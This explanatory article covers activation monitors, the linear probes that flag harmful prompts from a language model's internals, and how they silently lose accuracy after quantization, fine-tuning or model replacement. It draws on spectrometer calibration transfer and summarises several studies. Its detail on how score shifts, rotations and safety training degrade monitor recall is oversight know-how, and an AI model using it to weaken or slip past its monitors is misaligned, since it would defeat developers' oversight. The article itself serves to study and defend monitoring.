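# Keeping activation monitors accurate when the model changes: lessons from calibration transfer between instruments

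## What is an activation monitor, and how is it like a calibrated instrument?

An activation monitor is a small classifier that flags harmful requests or conduct by reading a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while turning a prompt into a reply. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all use such monitors. Developers fit a monitor to one version of a model. When the model's owner later compresses it, fine-tunes it or replaces it with a newer one, the monitor can start missing things it used to catch, without any error message.

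Analytical chemists have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A spectrometer measures how a material absorbs light, and a fitted formula, called the calibration, converts that measurement into a useful quantity, such as the protein content of wheat. When chemists use the same formula on a second spectrometer, the results are often inaccurate. They have developed methods for moving a calibration between instruments, known as calibration transfer, along with rules for choosing samples and routines for detecting drift. How much of this applies to language models is an open question.

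### Activations and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds an update computed partly from the vectors of earlier tokens. The running total is the residual stream, which *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) defines as "the running per-layer state that accumulates updates". Most monitors read the residual stream at a single layer, which gives them 4,096 numbers per token in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer open model from Meta, and 2,048 in Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

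Inside the monitor is the probe, the part that developers actually train. It is usually linear:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation vector, w is a vector with one weight for each number in x, and b is an offset. The dot product w · x multiplies each number in x by its weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far x lies along it. The monitor flags the input if the score is above a set value, called the threshold.

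To find w and b, a developer runs prompts labeled harmful or harmless through the model, records the activations and fits a logistic regression, which picks the weights that best separate the two groups. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) built four monitors this way. One was trained to detect harmful requests, one to detect personal information and one to detect high-stakes situations. The fourth was trained to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that only sound alarming, like a question about killing a computer process. Each monitor had at most 1,000 examples, 70% for fitting and 30% for testing, and x was the residual stream at the last token of the prompt.

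Activation monitors are attractive because they take little extra computing. The model has to compute its activations anyway, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), so the only extra work is running the probe. The usual alternative is to have a second language model screen the traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that this adds about 25% to the computing when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku screens prompts for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their linear probes did about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, and added almost no computing.

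The drawback of working on a model's internals is that a probe is limited to one model, while a text filter can screen text from any model. Duan describes activation monitors as "tied to the representation geometry of a specific checkpoint" (a checkpoint is one saved version of a model).

Probes can also fail when the inputs change, even if the model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple linear probe on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It missed 14% of short cyberattack requests and 99% of those placed inside very long prompts. That probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short attack barely changes the average for a long prompt. Calibration transfer addresses a different problem, where the inputs stay the same but the instrument reading them changes.

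### Two ways to score a monitor

The most common measure of a probe is the AUC (area under the curve), which some papers call AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUC does not depend on any threshold. It also does not depend on how common harmful prompts are, as Bakker and Louizos note in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026).

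That second property makes the AUC convenient for research but a bit misleading for deployment, where harmful prompts are very rare. If a service receives a million prompts a day and 100 are harmful, a threshold that flags 10% of the harmless prompts produces about 100,000 false alarms a day. At 1% there are still 10,000, and even if the monitor catches 80 of the 100 harmful prompts, fewer than one flag in a hundred is for a harmful prompt. People who have to deal with the flags therefore have no use for the probe's performance at a false-alarm rate of 10% or 30%.

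So a monitor on heavy traffic needs a different measure, recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The evaluator sets the threshold so that a chosen share of harmless prompts, say 1%, triggers a false alarm, then counts what share of the harmful prompts the monitor catches. For the same reason, Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold by weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Cunningham and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a negligible share of real traffic, and warn that the ordinary AUC is an unreliable guide to performance at low false-positive rates.

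A small drop in AUC can mean a large drop in recall at a low false-positive rate. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. Then an AUC of 0.99 corresponds to a recall of 83% at a 1% false-positive rate, an AUC of 0.95 to 50%, and an AUC of 0.90 to 30%. If AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the monitor therefore catches about 40% fewer harmful prompts at that false-positive rate. Real scores need not follow bell curves, but *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) reports a case that matches these figures. Its probe for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) went from an AUC of 0.99 to 0.95 when an attacker kept adjusting the prompts to evade it, and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was then 50%.

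Recall at a single false-positive rate is noisy when there are few harmless test prompts. With 1,000 balanced examples and 30% held out, Duan had at most about 150 harmless test prompts per monitor, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to only one or two prompts. The threshold, and therefore the recall, depends on the scores of those few. Cunningham and colleagues address this by averaging over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, with extra weight on the low end. That seems the better choice for comparing probes. Deciding whether to deploy one still requires picking an operating point, and testing the probe there requires a large set of harmless prompts.

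Neither the AUC nor the recall at a re-set threshold changes if a model update adds the same amount to every score, because the ranking of prompts stays the same. But the old threshold will be wrong for the new scores, so a company that keeps it will suddenly get many more false alarms or many more misses, even though the probe is fine.

### How a deployed model changes

Models in service seldom stand still. The common changes, roughly from lightest to heaviest, are these:

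- Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights and trains a small add-on, an adapter, which the owner can run alongside the model or merge into it; QLoRA does the same on top of a quantized model.
- Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, usually on a fairly small set of examples of the wanted behaviour.
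- Continued training feeds the model a large amount of new text, for instance to add recent knowledge or another language.
- Distillation trains a second model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of the first.
- Replacement puts a different model into service, often with a different number of layers and vectors of a different length.

A frozen probe is a probe fitted to one version of a model and used unchanged on a later version. It is stale if the change in the model has made it less accurate.

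Replacing the model with one of a different width is the safest case, because the failure is obvious. If the old w has 4,096 weights and the new x has 2,560 numbers, the dot product is undefined and the software crashes. Quantization and fine-tuning normally leave the width unchanged, and a replacement model can have the same width too. The formula then still produces a score, but nobody can tell from the score alone whether it still means anything.

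### Why the weights fit only one model

A toy example with two numbers per activation shows how a probe can fail when the model changes. Suppose the old model represents a harmful prompt as (3, 1) and a harmless one as (−3, 1). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 gives them scores of 3 and −3. Now suppose a new model holds the same information, but with the activations rotated by 90 degrees. The harmful prompt becomes (−1, 3) and the harmless one (−1, −3). The old probe now gives both a score of −1, even though the prompts are as far apart as before and a probe with w = (0, 1) would separate them perfectly.

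Could a real model turn its axes like that and still work? Yes, because each layer reads the residual stream through a matrix of weights, and the matrix can undo the turn. Write h for the residual stream as a row of numbers, W for the matrix that reads it, and Q for a rotation. As *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) sets out, replacing h with hQ and W with QᵀW gives

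(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW

since QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Everything downstream receives the same numbers as before. The outputs of the model are identical and its internal coordinates are completely different.

The invariance can fail at the step that rescales the stream before each layer. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), which credits the invariance to Ashkboos and colleagues (2024), notes that LayerNorm, a common version of this step, breaks it. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the numbers in the vector, which singles out one direction in the space. Llama and Qwen models use a variant without the subtraction, so the invariance holds for them once the variant's scaling factors are merged into the neighbouring weights.

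*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested whether models actually differ by a rotation, using several copies of the same small transformer trained from different random starting points. The copies' coordinate systems were related by what looked like a random rotation. A feature-reading tool fitted to one copy did worse on another than guessing the average activation. After a single rotation, estimated from one batch of activations, the tool worked nearly as well as it had on the original copy. The largest models in the study had only 70 million parameters, so the result may not hold for billion-parameter models from different companies.

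If the rotation is random, a frozen probe won't work. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular (the typical cosine is about 1/64), so the score contains almost none of the original signal. Bakker and Louizos ran essentially this test on full-sized models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a probe from one can be applied to the other without any adjustment. Probes for unsafe replies, moved between the two in both directions on two datasets, had an average AUC of 0.497, which is no better than guessing.

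A fine-tuned model is a much milder case because it starts from the old weights, and so with the same coordinates. How far those coordinates move depends on the training. McCann finds that the rotation account also holds between checkpoints of a single training run, so a long stretch of continued training could plausibly rotate the axes considerably, at least in small models.

### Protein in wheat

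Near-infrared spectroscopy measures how strongly a material absorbs light just beyond the red end of the visible range. Grain inspectors use it to measure protein, which affects what wheat is worth, because chemical analysis is slow. The US regulation *Reference methods and tolerances for near-infrared spectroscopy (NIRS) analyzers* (eCFR) specifies a combustion test as the official reference, in which a laboratory burns a sample, measures the nitrogen and calculates the protein from that. Phil Williams, a grain scientist who helped bring the infrared method into large-scale use, told the Nanaimo Bulletin that a chemical protein test takes about two hours and an infrared test about two minutes.

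The infrared instrument never measures protein directly. It shines light through the grain and records the absorbance (how much of the light the sample takes up) at many wavelengths. That list of numbers is the spectrum. Water and starch absorb in the same region as protein, so no single wavelength gives the answer, and the calibration has to combine many:

protein = b₀ + b₁A₁ + b₂A₂ + … + bₖAₖ

where each A is the absorbance at one wavelength and the b's are coefficients fitted on samples whose protein content a laboratory has already measured. With different letters, this is the formula of the linear probe.

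The US Department of Agriculture's official wheat calibration is based on more than 30,000 samples. It is now a neural network, though the department's corn calibration is still linear. According to USDA, the wheat data include 2,400 spectra of American wheat with about 6% to 19% protein, all from the same spectrometer, serial number 473.

Inspectors across the country use other spectrometers. Two instruments can give different readings for the same sample because of different lamps and detectors, small misalignments of the wavelength scale, or the temperature and humidity of the room (Mishra, Nikzad-Langerodi and colleagues, 2021, *Are standard sample measurements still needed to transfer multivariate calibration models*). The calibration then gives protein values that are too high or too low but look as plausible as correct ones. The regulation allows an official wheat analyzer to differ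 from the national standard instruments by at most 0.15 percent protein on average.

Chemists build a calibration on one instrument, called the parent, and transfer it to another, called the child. The classic way to make the calibration work on the child is to measure the same items, called transfer samples, on both instruments. Any difference between the readings must then come from the instruments, and a correction can remove it.

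### The correspondence

| Grain analysis | Activation monitoring |
|---|---|
| Instrument (spectrometer) | Language model |
| Parent and child instrument | Old and new version of the model |
| Spectrum: absorbance at many wavelengths | Activation vector x |
| Reference analysis (combustion test) | Label: harmful or harmless |
| Calibration: coefficients and intercept | Probe: weights w and offset b |
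| Transfer sample measured on both instruments | Prompt run through both models |

The first row takes some getting used to. For calibration transfer, the model has to be the instrument, because it turns a prompt into a list of numbers and is the part that somebody replaces. People usually think of the monitor as the measuring device and the model as the thing it measures.

All this is still a proposal. In its favour, the algebra is the same for instruments and monitors, and so are some of the tools. Spectroscopy's *Calibration Transfer Chemometrics, Part I* (2017) reports that many of the chemists' methods rest on a statistical procedure called Procrustes analysis, and Alpman and Altun use a form of it to carry probes from one language model to another. But chemists designed their methods for instruments that differ in a lamp or a detector. Retraining a network is a different kind of change,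 and we need experiments to find out whether the same corrections work on it.

Prompts are easier to preserve and share than the grain samples used to calibrate instruments, which age and have to be shipped. USDA's *Near-Infrared Transmittance Handbook* (2024) makes one division of the department responsible for preparing standard grain samples and sending them to inspection offices, and Mishra and colleagues name the lack of chemically stable samples and the distance between instruments as major obstacles to the classic method. A prompt doesn't decay, and a lab can copy it exactly and run it through the new model as often as it likes, for a fraction of a cent each time. To compare the new activations with the old ones, the lab also needs the old model or a record of its activations.

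## How much accuracy does an unchanged probe lose when its model is updated?

The loss ranges from almost nothing to enough to make a probe useless, depending on the update and on what the probe detects. Quantization causes little loss, but the evidence on fine-tuning conflicts. In June 2026, Duan found that fine-tuning often makes frozen probes stale. Four months later, Tsatsos (2026) found almost no loss after much heavier training in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

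### Duan's benchmark

Duan fitted the four monitors to each of two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-2-2B. The refusal-compliance monitor distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe but alarming ones. Duan then changed the models in twelve ways and ran the original probes on the changed models with the same test prompts.

Five of the twelve updates are forms of quantization. Three are LoRA adapters, trained for general instruction following, for refusing unsafe requests and for removing personal information from text. Three more are the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The last is a QLoRA adapter trained for refusals.

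The probes read six layers, with five probes per layer, each fitted on a different random 85% of the training examples. Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe is one cell of the benchmark, which gives 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells. Duan completed 2,520 of them. The rest needed quantized versions of Gemma that nobody had published.

Duan counts a cell as a big drop if its AUC falls by 0.05 or more, and as an operational failure if its AUC ends below 0.70. Duan set both thresholds before the full run and also required a starting AUC of at least 0.75, which every completed cell had.

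| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit quantization (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
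| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The 0.05 cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but with any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of the quantization cells count as big drops, compared with more than 35% of the cells in each fine-tuning row. Duan's explanation is that engineers design quantization to keep a model's outputs the same, which also leaves its activations mostly unchanged, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

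Merging an adapter makes no practical difference, since almost exactly the same cells fail whether or not it is merged. QLoRA looks worse than LoRA, but some of the gap may come from the training data, because the QLoRA row contains only refusal training while the LoRA row averages over three kinds of training.

The median LoRA cell loses less than 0.05, yet over 40% of the cells lose more. The damage is therefore uneven, and much of the unevenness comes from what the monitor detects:

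| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Change in recall at 5% false positives | Big drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
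| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points | 7.9% | 0% |

These figures combine all the updates, but a third of the cells are for quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 big drops. Among the fine-tuning cells alone, there was a big drop in 82% to 86% of the personal-information cells, about half of the harmful-request cells, 31% of the high-stakes cells and 8% to 12% of the refusal-compliance cells.

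The recall columns show larger losses than the AUC column. For high-stakes situations, the median AUC loss is only 0.014, but the median loss of recall at a 1% false-positive rate is almost 12 percentage points. The 1% figures are noisy because there were so few harmless test prompts. The personal-information monitor seems to be an exception, since it lost less recall at 1% than the harmful-request monitor did, but its recall was probably already low before the update. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a recall of only about 19% at that false-positive rate.

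Duan suggests that the personal-information probe loses so much accuracy because spotting an actual phone number or address in otherwise similar text depends on fine detail in the activations, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than a broad distinction such as harmfulness. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model specifically on handling personal information, which may have contributed. But the refusal-compliance probe held up well under refusal training, so training a behaviour doesn't always break the monitor for it.

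### Tsatsos's transfer study

Tsatsos started from four base models, which have been pretrained but not yet post-trained into assistants: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has two successors built from the same weights. One is the developer's chat model. The other is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek's larger model R1. That is far more training than a typical LoRA adapter gets.

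The probe was a logistic regression, fitted on the base model and applied unchanged to both successors. The prompts came from XSTest, a public test set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The unsafe prompts are counterparts to the safe ones and use the same alarming words. For example, a question about killing a computer process has a counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by type and tested the probe on each group after training it on the other seven.

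| Base model | AUC on the base model | Change on the distilled model | Rotation | Change on the chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

None of the eight changes is close to a big drop by Duan's criterion. On a second set of prompts that the probes had never been trained on, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. But the test is small, and the confidence intervals for the distilled models reach down to −0.045. Those intervals are also too narrow, because the eight rounds share most of their training prompts. Tsatsos therefore reports similar accuracy and does not claim to have shown no loss.

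The rotation columns give the angle between the old and new versions of what Tsatsos calls the safety direction, the line from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. A rotation of 35 degrees has only a modest effect on the AUC. If safe and unsafe prompts form two equal round clouds and the only change is a rotation by an angle θ, the separation between them along the old probe's direction shrinks to cos θ of its original size, or 82% at 35 degrees. A new probe fitted to the distilled Llama model reaches an AUC of 0.930, and cutting the separation to 82% would lower that to about 0.886. The frozen probe scored 0.897. Across the eight successors, there was no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUC.

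The frozen probes' scores also stayed up because safe and unsafe prompts were slightly easier to tell apart in the successors. A new probe fitted to a successor always beat the original probe on the base model. So on the distilled Llama model, the frozen probe was only 0.011 below its score on the base model but 0.033 below a new probe. Across all eight successors, frozen probes scored between 0.006 and 0.033 below new ones. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar effect for probes that detect true statements. In OLMo-3, a family of open models, new probes made fewer errors after post-training, regardless of the number of training examples.

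Tsatsos also checked whether the probes detect anything that isn't obvious from the words, by comparing them with a classifier that uses only counts of short letter sequences in the prompt. On XSTest the classifier reached an AUC of 0.728, well below the probes' 0.88 to 0.93. The probes scored lower on the second prompt set, which draws on OR-Bench, a benchmark with 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. There the text classifier reached 0.640 and the probes 0.67 to 0.84, and for Llama the advantage was only 0.03.

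At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the same OR-Bench prompts. So the probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. This may be one reason they stay so accurate after updates, since updating the model doesn't change a prompt's wording.

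### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree less than it seems from their headline numbers. Duan's refusal-compliance monitor, the most stable of the four, uses XSTest, as Tsatsos's study does. So both studies find that frozen probes are fairly stable on harmful versus safe prompts from XSTest. Duan's personal-information monitor, which accounts for 360 of the 768 big drops, has no counterpart in Tsatsos's study.

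But the choice of monitor can't explain everything, because two studies of harmful-request monitors got very different results. Duan's harmful-request monitor had a big drop in about half of its fine-tuned cells. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested 16 updates between publicly released models, two of them on two datasets, for 18 comparisons. The largest change in AUC was 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes would count as stale under Duan's criteria. Shire and Kim also trained nine LoRA versions of Mistral-7B, where the median loss was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's.

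Results for XSTest also conflict. Bakker and Louizos repeated Duan's test on two Qwen2.5 models with adapters trained on refusals. According to Shire and Kim, ordinary probes in that test lost an average of 0.051 to 0.097 AUC across layers. Some kinds of fine-tuning evidently do make XSTest probes less accurate.

Where in the prompt the probe reads could matter. Duan used the last token of a prompt in chat format, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens. In chat format, the last token is usually a formatting marker just before the model's reply. Fine-tuning changes that reply, so activations at this token could plausibly shift more than those at other tokens. Averaging also reduces the effect of shifts in a single token.

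Shire and Kim's results suggest that a probe may lose more accuracy when it reads only the last position. When they averaged over many tokens, as they normally did, updating OLMo-2 from the base model to a fine-tuned model raised the AUC by 0.003. When they read only the last position, the update lowered it by 0.048, just short of a big drop. The second test also used a different layer, so the position may not be the whole cause. Probes that read the model's replies can lose accuracy too. In a check on 12 cells, Duan found a loss of 0.082 for these probes, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

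The prompt format also differed. Tsatsos used plain text without a chat template, the markers that normally surround a user's message. This allows a clean comparison with a base model, but people normally use chat models with the template, and fine-tuning on chats might mostly affect how the model processes text in that format. This explanation isn't well supported, though, because half of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons used the template for the chat models, and in those the AUC changed by less than 0.005.

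Layer choice probably explains part of the gap. Duan counted all six layers equally, while Tsatsos used the layer that worked best before the update, as a developer would, and so did Shire and Kim. When Shire and Kim looked at other layers, they found AUC losses of up to 0.106. Tsatsos tested every layer with a simpler kind of probe and found no loss above 0.030. Duan's six-layer average may therefore overstate how often a monitor at a well-chosen layer would suffer a big drop.

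The subject of the training may matter more than the amount, which could explain why DeepSeek's distillation on 800,000 samples did less harm than a small adapter. The distillation data taught general reasoning, while two of Duan's three adapters, and all of Bakker and Louizos's, were trained for narrow purposes close to what the monitors detect. Tsatsos also looked briefly at versions of at least three of the base models trained only by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers). Their activations had hardly changed, and the AUC moved by at most 0.002, so they couldn't serve as a test.

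Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and Shire and Kim call the difference between their LoRA results and the earlier ones unexplained. The best-supported explanation is the property being monitored, which makes a sevenfold difference within Duan's benchmark, where everything else is equal. Token position and the subject of the training are reasonable guesses. Because the results disagree, a developer can infer little about one monitor from a good result for another, even on the same updated model.

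### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Duan's have 2 and 7 billion parameters, Shire and Kim's have at most 9 billion, and Tsatsos's have at most 32 billion. Some results for larger models come from a study with a different purpose, *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (2026). Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented documents to give them false beliefs, such as that a fictitious AI company exists. To see what else had changed, they used frozen probes that detect whether a statement is true.

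The probes were fitted to the original models on simple true and false statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. After the fine-tuning, they still did well on such statements. Their AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.98 on Qwen3-14B and to 0.96 on Llama-3.3-70B, and it stayed at 1.00 on the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The same probes did worse at distinguishing real things, like penicillin, from fictional ones, like the One Ring. On Qwen3-14B the AUC for this task fell from 0.84 to 0.65, which is close to useless, while on Llama-3.3-70B it fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. Further fine-tuning on chats then raised the Qwen figure to 0.91, higher than before any of the training. Updates can evidently help a frozen probe as well as harm it. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference between the two models, since Llama did slightly worse than Qwen on the simple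 statements.

The Qwen probe may not have been wrong, though. When Nutter and colleagues asked the fine-tuned Qwen models directly, the models gave the Tyrell Corporation (from the film *Blade Runner*) a 53% chance of being real, up from 3% for the original model. If the probe detects what the model treats as true, part of the fall in AUC may occur because the probe correctly detects that the model now treats some false statements as true. Harmfulness monitors face less of this ambiguity, because their labels describe the prompt and the developer wants the same answer however the model interprets it.

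### When the AUC hides the damage

Duan and Tsatsos both rely mainly on the AUC, which can't show whether the old threshold still works. Shire and Kim tested this by setting each threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on the old model and keeping it for the new one.

The worst case was the update from the Mistral-7B base model to its chat version. The AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, but the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. With a million harmless prompts a day, the probe would raise about 150,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Recall also rose, from 40% to 79%, because scores had gone up for both harmful and harmless prompts.

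Scores can also fall, which is more dangerous because nobody notices when an alarm fails to go off. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's chat model, the share of harmful prompts caught at the old threshold fell from 74% to 37%, although the AUC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973. This was the only one of the 18 comparisons in which the false-positive rate fell by at least half. It at least doubled in ten others and changed by less than a factor of two in the remaining seven.

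Eight of the ten increases came from the half of the study that used plain-text prompts, and seven of those eight followed updates from a base model to a chat model. The half with chat templates had only two, so the problem may be milder for a company that updates from one chat model to the next. Shire and Kim point out that the kind of update and the prompt format changed together in their design, so it is impossible to tell which one matters.

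The LoRA experiments kept the model and the prompt format fixed and changed the training data. After 25 steps of training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the false-positive rate was off target by a factor of about 1.6, averaged over the layers. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related examples, it was off by a factor of about 10. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact factors could vary. Safety training is a common reason to update a model, and in these runs it shifted the safety monitor's false-positive rate the most.

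## What changes inside the model when a probe goes wrong?

An update can spoil a frozen probe in four ways. It can shift all the scores by the same amount, stretch or shrink them, rotate the direction in which harmful prompts differ from harmless ones, or erase that difference from the activations. Each fault has a counterpart in spectrometers and needs a different remedy.

### Four faults and their remedies

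The simplest fault is a shift. If an update adds the same vector d to every activation, each score becomes

w · (x + d) + b = old score + w · d

so all the scores move by the same amount. The prompts keep their ranking, and the AUC stays the same for the old probe and for a newly trained one. Recall at the old threshold falls if the scores have moved down. If they have moved up, it rises, and so do the false alarms. Moving the threshold by w · d fixes the monitor. A spectrometer with a baseline offset has the same fault: it adds a constant to the absorbance at every wavelength, and all its protein values are off by the same amount.

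Scores can also stretch or shrink, as if all were multiplied by the same positive number. This doesn't change the ranking either, so the AUC again stays the same for both the old probe and a new one. But when scores shrink, many harmful prompts that scored just above the threshold fall below it. A new threshold is enough to fix this too. The counterpart in an instrument is a change in gain, which multiplies every reading. *Calibration Transfer, Part VI*, a column in the magazine Spectroscopy, lists the gain and offset settings of the detector electronics among the causes of unstable readings.

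A rotation is harder to repair. The activations still separate harmful from harmless prompts, but along a new direction, and the old weights capture only part of the difference. AUC and recall fall, and moving the threshold can reduce misses or false alarms only by increasing the other. A new probe works as well as the old one did before the update. The lab can train one or map the new activations back onto the old coordinates (realignment). A similar problem occurs in a spectrometer when the wavelength scale shifts. The absorbance that used to appear at one wavelength now appears at its neighbour, so each coefficient multiplies the wrong number. A change in line shape also mixes up the readings, as when an instrument with coarser resolution spreads a sharp peak over several wavelengths. In both cases the spectrum still contains the information about protein.

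If the model stops representing the property, the probe's AUC drops toward 0.5 and a new probe does no better, just as no formula can recover a reading from a dead detector. The lab then has to look for a signal in another layer or use a different kind of monitor, such as a text classifier.

Chemists sometimes correct these faults one at a time. The method in *Calibration transfer between different spectrometers by wavelength correspondence* (2024) first matches the wavelengths of the two instruments and finally adjusts the slope and bias of the predictions to correct gain and offset.

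### A worked example

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful prompts follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-positive rate. For two such curves with means D apart, the AUC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Recall at this threshold is Φ(D − 2.33) as long as the harmless scores don't change. The table shows what each fault does if the lab keeps the old threshold.

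| Change | False-positive rate | Recall | AUC of old probe | AUC of new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| All scores shift by −0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| All scores shrink by a quarter | 0.1% | 46% | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Signal rotates by 30 degrees | 1% | 61% | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| Signal weakens from D = 3 to D = 2.6 | 1% | 61% | 0.967 | 0.967 |

After the shift, the monitor misses 43% of harmful prompts instead of 25%, but a lab that checks only the AUC would find nothing wrong. The monitor also raises fewer false alarms, which people may welcome. The shrinkage does more damage than the shift, also without changing the AUC.

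The rotation reduces the distance between the two curves to 3 × cos 30° = 2.6. To restore 75% recall, the lab would have to lower the threshold to about 1.92, which would raise the false-positive rate to 2.7%. The AUC does fall this time, but only by 0.016, which is easy to dismiss even though recall has dropped by 14 points. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes between different models, recall at a 10% false-positive rate also fell more than the AUC did.

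A 30-degree rotation and a weakening of the signal to D = 2.6 produce the same results with the old probe and can be distinguished only by using the new one.

The example is simpler than a real model because it assumes that the rotation doesn't change the harmless scores. Usually the harmless activations rotate too, so their scores also shift. In the earlier toy example, the 90-degree rotation also moved the average score from 0 to −1.

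Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, compared remedies for a failing probe on artificial data. A pure shift in the scores cut accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55%, close to guessing, but did not change AUC. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the loss when the signal had instead weakened relative to the noise. Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones to find out which has happened. A pure shift gives a line with slope 1 that does not pass through the origin. A rotation gives a flatter line with scatter around it, because prompts that used to have the same score no longer do.

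### Which faults do real updates cause?

Most of the updates that Shire and Kim studied appear to shift and stretch the probe's scores on harmless prompts. They shifted and stretched the old scores to match the mean and standard deviation after the update, then counted how many exceeded the threshold. In the preregistered half of the study, this method estimated the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 for 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 46 when they only shifted the scores.

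Many of those were easy cases because the rate hardly changed. In the 22 where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, a shift plus a stretch was close enough in 17, and a shift alone in only 9. The method needs scores from after the update, so it can be used to explain a change but not to forecast one. It also covers only false alarms, since it uses no harmful prompts.

The worst loss of recall in the study, from 74% to 37% between two versions of Mistral's chat model, looks like an almost pure shift in the probe's scores. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a downward shift of about one standard deviation would lower recall that much and cut the false-positive rate to about a twentieth of its earlier value. Shire and Kim measured almost exactly that drop in the false-positive rate.

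For the update from the Mistral base model to its chat version, the same calculation predicts a false-positive rate of about 10.5%, but the measured rate was 15.12%. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold, the false-positive rate returned to 1%, but recall was 35%, down from 40% before the update.

Their LoRA experiments show why safety training disturbed the threshold more than general training did. Only the part of a shift that lies along the probe's weights affects the score. Shire and Kim measured how far the average harmless prompt moved, counting each activation number in units of its own standard deviation. After 25 steps on general instructions it had moved 29 units, of which only about 0.04 were along the probe's direction. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF it had moved 51 units, about 2 of them along the probe's direction and toward the harmful side. (Training a model directly against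 a probe can also push scores across the old threshold while the two classes stay separable, according to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026).)

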